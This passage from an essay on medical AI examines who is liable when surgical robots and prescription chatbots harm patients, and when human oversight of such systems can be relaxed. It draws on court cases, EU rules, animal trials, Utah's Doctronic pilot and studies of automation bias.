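A manufacturer that knows of a danger also has to warn the right people. Justice Owens of the Washington Supreme Court describes a dispute over this duty in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017). In September 2008, surgeon Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. Bildsten had performed at least 80 open prostate operations but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's operation was the first he performed with the robot unsupervised.

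Intuitive Surgical had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39 and he had had three such surgeries, and because of his weight Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore. Afterwards he was incontinent and could not walk without help, and he died about four years later.

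The Taylors settled with the surgeon and with Harrison Medical Center, the hospital that had bought the robot, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. Taylor's widow argued on appeal that Intuitive should have warned the hospital too. Intuitive relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer can fulfill its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who then advises them.

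The court rejected that defense. A doctor's job includes passing warnings on to patients, but not to the hospital, which has its own duty to decide who may use the robot. A hospital can't set sensible requirements for using a machine if it doesn't know the risks. Harrison had approved Bildsten after two supervised operations. Owens compared the robot to an airplane, whose manual both the pilot and the airline need.

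The court also held that strict liability applies to claims about inadequate warnings, so a new jury would have to decide whether the warnings were adequate, regardless of how careful the company had been. But the court did not find that a missing warning had injured Taylor. It ordered a retrial, at which Intuitive could still argue that Bildsten's negligence was the real cause of the injury.

Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, called the decision an outlier that courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow. The firm clearly sympathized with manufacturers, but the decision does interpret a Washington statute and doesn't bind courts in other states. The court's reasoning seems at least as strong for robots that act on their own. In the bile duct example, the hospital needed to know about the robot's trouble with inflammation even more than the surgeon did, because the hospital decided that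 three operations were enough practice.

### Developers, health systems and surgeons

Courts have decided few cases about AI in surgery. In June 2026, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper on how liability might work, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026). It mostly applies existing types of legal claims to new situations.

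Developers could be liable for a defective design, poor testing, or failing to warn users of a known limit, such as a lack of validation in a particular group of patients. Health systems could be liable if they adopt a system without vetting it, neglect its updates, or keep using it after its performance declines. Surgeons still make the final decision, and they could be negligent if they follow a recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognized as wrong.

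Hashimoto and colleagues describe a bile duct injury that happens only because failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon combine. They don't assign any of the three a fixed share of liability. A court would have to decide how much each failure contributed, and reasonable juries could disagree.

The surgeon is in the most awkward position. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because they expect doctors to check critical information themselves. That is reasonable when there is time, but the surgeon in the duct example had three seconds. Ignoring the software might not protect her either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that the public would not judge clinicians less liable if they rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care. Survey answers may not predict verdicts, though jurors are drawn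 from the public. Santangelo and colleagues add that once a validated tool becomes normal practice, a doctor could be criticized for unreasonably failing to use it.

The white paper also proposes that surgeons obtain certificates for particular AI tools. If a surgeon then used a tool without the certificate and didn't tell the patient, she might be liable for failing to obtain informed consent even if she operated well. The surgeon in the duct example had used the robot only three times before, which her patient would probably have wanted to know.

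Companies and hospitals may try to settle by contract which of them pays damages. A hospital that agrees to reimburse the manufacturer for any damages could end up paying for a defect it had no means of finding. Santangelo and colleagues stress, however, that a contract can't erase duties the law imposes.

### The new European rules on defective products

European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write new rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market after that date, so robots that hospitals already own will stay under the older rules. European courts will probably have to apply both sets for years.

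As Santangelo and colleagues explain, the directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells diagnostic software that isn't part of a robot can therefore face the same kind of claim as a robot's manufacturer. Courts will be able to order the disclosure of evidence. They will also presume that a product was defective, or that its defect caused the injury, if technical or scientific complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

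Suppose the man with the bile duct injury sued under these rules and obtained the manufacturer's test results, which showed that few test patients had severe inflammation. He couldn't explain how the network processed the image of his ducts, and perhaps nobody could. But an expert could testify that the shortage of such patients probably explains the error, and the manufacturer might then have to show otherwise. Relying on this testimony would be much easier for him than proving exactly how the neural network failed.

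He would still need records of the operation. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but for AI-enabled medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028. Six months is also rather short, because he has spent most of that time recovering from a second operation and may not yet have seen a lawyer.

The directive doesn't make it easier to prove that a surgeon or hospital was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help with such claims, but it withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national law, and countries differ on how a patient must prove causation and what a court may presume. As a result, patients will probably sue manufacturers even where the hospital made the worse mistake, because the case against the manufacturer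 will be easier to prove.

Santangelo and colleagues caution that how countries adopt the directive could still affect liability. Under the directive, manufacturers can still argue in their defense that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may restrict this defense. For a robot that continues to learn after its sale, that national choice could decide whether the patient receives any compensation.

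### Robots as "electronic persons"

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots should become "electronic persons", legally responsible for making good any damage they caused. Esposito and colleagues note that the Parliament also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, because high autonomy makes it harder to identify a single responsible party.

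The argument for electronic persons is mainly practical. A company is already a legal person that can own money and be sued. If the robot that cut the duct had the same status, the man could sue it without first working out whether the engineers, the hospital or the surgeon was at fault. His compensation would come from money that the robot's manufacturer and users had set aside.

Experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in a 2018 open letter, partly because they thought the idea exaggerated what robots could do. A robot also has no money of its own, so people would have to fund any compensation. If they set aside €200,000 and an injured patient's care costs €500,000, the manufacturer might use the robot's legal status to avoid paying the remaining €300,000. The law could make the manufacturer cover the difference, but compulsory insurance would do the same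 job more simply.

The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a judgment against a company gives its managers a reason to behave better. A robot has no such managers, so a judgment against it matters only if some person or organization has to pay. The Commission never proposed the new status, and by 2020 the Parliament itself had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

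Making a robot a legal person would not make it a moral agent, just as the Whanganui River did not become a moral agent when New Zealand declared it a legal person in 2017.

### Compensation when nobody is to blame

The duct injury is difficult for the law, as well as for philosophers who write about responsibility gaps, because it resulted from the robot's continued learning and nobody could have foreseen it. Negligence claims fail because nobody was careless. Strict product liability doesn't require carelessness, but it does require a defect. The manufacturer could argue that a robot that injures fewer patients than surgeons do is not defective merely because it injured this one. Even if the court found a defect, the manufacturer might escape liability because nobody could have discovered it. The man could then be left without compensation.

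Legislators can compensate injured patients without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand does this for injuries from medical treatment through a public scheme, and in return largely prevents patients from suing for damages. A fund for robot injuries could do the same on a smaller scale, with manufacturers and hospitals paying a small amount for each operation. If a robot's continued learning makes operations safer for everyone else, it seems fair that those who benefit should help pay when a patient is injured. Flat payments would give a manufacturer little reason to improve a bad robot, so the fund should probably charge more for robots with worse safety records.

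Money helps less when a patient wants to know why he was hurt. Several of the settlements that Keenan and colleagues list were for undisclosed sums, and a private settlement need not include an explanation. A Korean ethics professor argues in ZDNet Korea that injured patients need to be able to find out what happened as well as recover their losses. A fund could investigate each injury and give the patient its findings. It might learn more than a court would, because engineers and nurses have less reason to keep quiet when they don't expect a lawsuit.

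Compensation can't establish who was at fault, and nobody should be blamed if nobody did anything wrong. The greater risk is that a fund pays patients so easily that nobody investigates the cases in which someone was to blame. A patient cut by a robot would receive the same sum whether the cut was unforeseeable or the manufacturer had hidden its test results, so a regulator would still need to find out which it was.

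## The view that humans should keep control of medical decisions for now

A hospital could avoid many disputes over responsibility by leaving medical decisions to people. Many clinicians, lawmakers and philosophers want hospitals to do this, at least for now, for several reasons. Better machines would remove some of these reasons but would not weaken the others.

### Which reasons would lapse if machines improved

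Machines can fail badly in unfamiliar cases. The robot that cut the wrong duct had learned from few examples of inflamed gallbladders, and a reminder robot may have no suitable response to a patient who refuses a blood thinner because she no longer minds having a stroke. Nurses also misjudge unfamiliar patients, but they are more likely than a machine to notice that something is odd and ask for help. This reason for human control is about performance, so it would no longer apply to a particular task once a machine had shown that it could either handle the unusual cases or recognize them and hand them over.

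People also need to be able to stop errors before they spread. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug harms her own patients, whereas the same mistake in a program that every clinic uses could harm thousands of people in a week. If machines made fewer errors, people could watch fewer of their decisions but would still need a way to switch the machines off, because companies update the software and even a reliable program may have to deal with a new drug or disease.

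The surveys of public opinion suggest that some patients want a person to decide. This reason still holds if the machine is more accurate, since a patient can refuse a machine's care without proving that it is worse, just as she can refuse a pill. Her preference gives her a good claim to see a doctor herself, but it doesn't entitle her to stop her neighbor from using the machine, as defenders of the argument sometimes imply.

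The final reason for keeping humans in control is that somebody has to answer to the patient. Telling a daughter that a robot has an excellent record with other patients doesn't explain why nobody called before her mother's stroke. This reason would hold however accurate robots became, unless they could answer for themselves. Yet a person can answer for a decision without having made it. A hospital's chief pharmacist, for example, answers for a dispensing machine although she doesn't watch it fill each bottle.

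"For now" applies only to the requirement that a person make or approve each decision. For a given task, this requirement should end when good evidence shows that the machine does at least as well without it, including in hard cases. Patients will still need someone who is accountable for the machine, someone who can stop it, and a human alternative if they ask for one.

### Meaningful human control

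A person can be present while a machine works and still control nothing important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of an operator whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they set out to explain what real control would require. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to self-driving cars and suggest it matters in healthcare.

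Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it is her own and would respond to strong reasons for acting differently. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the first condition, and a man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbor doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these conditions to a machine and the people around it, calling the adapted version of the first "tracing" and of the second "tracking."

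Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the circumstances were different. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a reminder robot can seem respectful because it accepts every refusal. If it would also accept a refusal from a patient who wrongly thinks she has already taken the tablet, it isn't tracking respect for her choice.

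The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Suppose a robot's engineers know its limits but assume that doctors are responsible for it, while the doctors accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

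Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may have acted much earlier, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. People can also make tracking easier by simplifying the machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a clinic could let a reminder robot carry only drugs that a patient can safely miss.

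They acknowledge that people can meet their standard for meaningful control over a machine and still use it badly. The manager who switched off the reminder robot's alerts to save staff time meets both conditions, since the robot does what he wants and he understands the danger and his own role, yet the woman still has her stroke. The standard makes it clear that he is to blame, but it doesn't establish whether the robot should follow the patient's reasons, the doctor's or the manager's. People have to settle that by moral argument before they can judge whether the robot tracks the right reasons.

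### SRT-H and the gallbladder

In July 2025, a team from Johns Hopkins University and other institutions reported that a robot called SRT-H had performed the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon steering it. According to *SRT-H* (2025), the robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and which it had not encountered in training.

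SRT-H uses two neural networks to control a da Vinci robot, as *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains. Every three seconds, the first network, a planner, processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical field, and writes an instruction for the next of 17 steps, such as "grab gallbladder". If it estimates that the robot needs to correct its last movement, it sends a correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network converts the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

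Both networks learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the training data, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. The team included mistakes on purpose by putting the instruments in a bad position, for example after a missed grasp, and then demonstrating how to recover.

This training seems to have mattered, because the robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. The planner chose the right next step 97 percent of the time and correctly decided whether to make a correction 95 percent of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70 percent of the time. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 percent longer. A person still had to load the clips and change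 the instruments.

The corrections are evidence of tracking, since the robot changed its movements when the situation called for it. It also worked when the researchers added red dye that looked like blood. But a surgeon also has to respond to reasons to stop. If she can't tell the ducts apart, she may call a colleague or switch to open surgery. The eight successes don't show that SRT-H would recognize such a case, and the team was still exploring ways for it to signal uncertainty. Eight operations are also a small sample, since a robot that failed 30 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding in all eight.

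The tracing condition is easy to meet in a laboratory, where the researchers know the machine well and are clearly responsible for it. In a hospital, that role would fall to a surgeon who had not built the robot. She could read the written instructions to see what the robot was about to do and correct it by voice, but she could not tell from them how the network had identified the tube it was about to clip. She would also need to know the conditions in which the robot tends to fail, and its developers can't teach her that until they have tested it in living bodies, which bleed and move with each breath.

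### Trials in living animals

An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, stitched intestines in live pigs, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In a newer trial, described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul attached sensors to surgeons' ordinary instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They used the demonstrations to train a system that controls two robot arms. The system then completed the operation in three of four other live rabbits.

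The surgeon kept more control in this trial than one would assume from the success rate. The surgeon told the system which phase of the operation it was in, because the network meant to recognize the phase stopped working properly with the endoscope used on the live animals. The system could also use its electrical cutting tool only if an operator allowed it. Yee and colleagues therefore don't claim full autonomy. They had first trained and tested designs on rabbit cadavers, but found that this training didn't change any decision the system made in the live animals. That is a good reason not to assume that SRT-H's results on removed organs would carry over to patients.

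Similarly, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins warn in *SurgVIL* that a system trained only on artificial organs may work well on them but fail when the tissue looks different. Adding videos of real surgery to the training data substantially improved performance on real tissue, including gallbladders in which the positions of the duct and artery were reversed.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from two live pigs. A surgeon controlled the robots from a console throughout, so the study is not evidence about whether robots can operate autonomously.

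### Utah's prescription chatbot

Utah has gone further, though with software rather than a robot. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes injections and drugs for pain management and ADHD. The chatbot can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. It checks the prescription in a national pharmacy database, asks the patient about their health, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

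Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the chatbot would then renew drugs in that class on its own. Reviewing 250 renewals is enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. Even if none of them harmed anyone, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Doctronic told Utah's regulators that, in its own review of 500 urgent care cases, its system had matched physicians' treatment plans 99.2 percent of the time. In a paper by the company's scientists, which no independent experts had reviewed, the system's diagnosis matched the doctor's in 80 percent of 500 telehealth consultations, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Both figures can be right, because a doctor and a chatbot may disagree about which virus a patient has and still both recommend rest. Neither figure is much evidence about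 prescription renewals, which depend on whether a drug that suited the patient six months ago still does.

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board raised this problem in a letter in the spring asking the state to halt the pilot. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, said they had learned of the pilot from the news. Speaking for himself, he added that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a bleeding ulcer. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician must then judge whether the drug caused it. A woman who says she stopped taking her blood thinner because she bruises easily may also be giving her doctor an important warning.

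The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. It later published five months of results, described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the chatbot did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
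| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this was too cautious | 87 |

These results are encouraging for a new system, and the 65 cases are not necessarily errors, since a doctor can ask for a test that turns out to be normal. But without review, all 65 patients would have received their drugs before anyone looked further. The doctors also relied on information the chatbot had gathered, so if it failed to ask about bruising, the doctor might never have known of a reason to disagree.

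Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute. In January the FDA declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview. In July a spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping patients safe. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission.

It is also unclear who would be liable if a renewal harmed a patient. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, so an injured patient might be able to collect compensation. But Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the company's contract with the state unclear about its accountability for injuries. As long as doctors review each renewal, a patient could also try to sue the doctor who approved it, but automatic renewal would remove that option.

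In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to automate them soon. The state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Its five-member oversight board was made up of AI specialists and included no doctors. This is a weakness by the standard of tracing, because an AI specialist may understand the software well but not know how an ulcer affects a patient on blood thinners.

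### The case against waiting

People who want machines to decide sooner can point out that human control also harms patients. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, and Utah's officials make the same argument about rural areas, where clinicians are scarce. If a woman runs out of her blood thinner on Friday and can't see a doctor for two weeks, the delay could cause the stroke that the doctor's review was meant to prevent. If she would otherwise have no doctor, it would be unfair to compare the chatbot with a careful doctor who knows her well.

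Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that lawmakers hope automatic renewals will free doctors for more important work. This could help many patients, since refill requests make up about 80 percent of prescription activity, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*. A nurse with less paperwork might have time to ask why a patient has stopped taking her tablets.

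A stronger argument is that human review can make a good machine's decisions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A doctor who reviews all 1,000 catches 10 of the mistakes but wrongly overrules the machine in 30 other cases. Patients suffer 40 mistakes instead of 20, and the hospital has paid for the doctor's time. Review helps only if the doctor can tell when the machine is wrong, and being good at the task herself doesn't guarantee that she can.

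Experiments suggest that this problem is real. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh at Stanford, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76 percent for those who could consult the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who used only ordinary resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it gained little from its greater accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better and increase it when the person was better.

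Like the written ethics dilemmas, the diagnostic cases came with the relevant facts already picked out, but the results still undermine the common assumption that adding a doctor can only make a machine safer. They don't support automatic renewals in Utah yet, because nobody has shown that Doctronic is better than doctors at deciding on renewals. No trial could establish the claim by one of its founders that it is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

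Some of the pilot's defenders question their opponents' motives instead. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' fears about their livelihoods. Some doctors probably do have such fears, but companies also stand to gain from automatic renewals, and neither side's motives affect whether a blood thinner is safe for a patient with an ulcer.

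### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomized trial in Pakistan, reported in 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

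The trial shows that trained doctors often fail to correct bad advice. But it doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups was due to automation bias, because the other group received good advice, which may have raised its scores. A third group with no advice would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The sample was also small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients than with written cases.

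Supervisors can also lose the skills they need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

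One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. The study was observational, so other changes could also have contributed, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. Three months is too short to tell whether the skill would have kept declining or come back with practice. But if reliance on the AI was the cause, it is a serious problem for human control, because using the AI may gradually make doctors worse at catching its mistakes, which is what the hospital relies on them to do.

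Hospitals can address both problems. A doctor could record her own decision before seeing the machine's, at least in a random sample of cases. Supervisors could occasionally insert known errors to see how many the reviewers catch, and doctors could regularly work without the machine. These measures take time, which the machine was supposed to save. A hospital that won't spend that time has a weak case for calling its reviewers a safeguard, and the reviewers may become moral crumple zones, who take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

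### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

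An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That would cover an autonomous surgical robot. A simple reminder robot may not be a medical device, so Article 14 might not apply to it. European legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for some other systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

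Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, and the type of oversight it requires depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view. The article's weakness is that it mostly regulates what overseers *can* do. The surgeon in the duct example had a pedal that would stop the robot, but only three seconds to see that she needed it. A company would have trouble arguing that such oversight was effective, though the article sets no minimum time.

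Some American states reserve certain decisions for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with patients, but therapists may still use it for administrative work.

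California's law restricts a machine's power to refuse care but not to approve it. That makes sense for insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. Utah's chatbot can similarly renew a drug by itself but sends doubtful cases to a doctor. But a mistaken renewal can injure the patient, and a rule that restricts only refusals would not prevent that. Utah could run its pilot because it had created a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive some laws for companies that test new technology. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

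### When to relax control over one task

Evidence could justify relaxing human control over one narrow task long before it justified doing so for medicine in general. One such task is renewing a prescription for one common blood pressure drug for 90 days at the same dose. The most useful study would randomly assign patients to ordinary care, to a chatbot whose decisions a doctor reviews, or to a chatbot alone. Comparing the two chatbot groups would test whether the doctor's review helps. If patients did just as well without the review, the main reason for keeping it would no longer apply.

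Utah plans to track access to refills, delays, patients' satisfaction and emergency visits. These are sensible measures, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the chatbot or a mild winter had caused a drop in emergency visits. A trial should also count patients' falls, kidney problems and days without their drug. It should include patients who can't easily get an appointment, because they have the most to gain.

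The trial would have to be large. If the chance of serious harm from a renewal is *p*, the chance that *n* renewals all cause no serious harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops below 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Ruling out a rate of harm above 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 renewals in a row with no serious harm, twelve times as many as the 250 that Utah planned to review in each class. If ordinary care also harms some patients, researchers would need to compare the two rates, which could take many more renewals.

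Rare dangers may not turn up even then, so the researchers should also test the chatbot with actors who play difficult patients. One might mention in passing that she feels faint when she stands up. Another might say that she could be pregnant, which matters because some blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus. The chatbot should report both warnings to a doctor. The researchers should test doctors with the same actors, because it would be unfair to require the chatbot to catch every warning if doctors miss a third of them.

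If the results were good, the state could let the chatbot renew that drug without review. Mello warns that once an AI system is in use, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny. The permission should therefore cover only the version that researchers tested, and reviews should resume after any major update until the new version has passed too. A named doctor should be able to suspend renewals and be required to explain a bad one to the patient, and independent doctors should keep checking a random sample. Permission to renew a blood pressure drug would not extend to blood thinners, nor would it let a robot decide what to do when a woman refuses her medicine.
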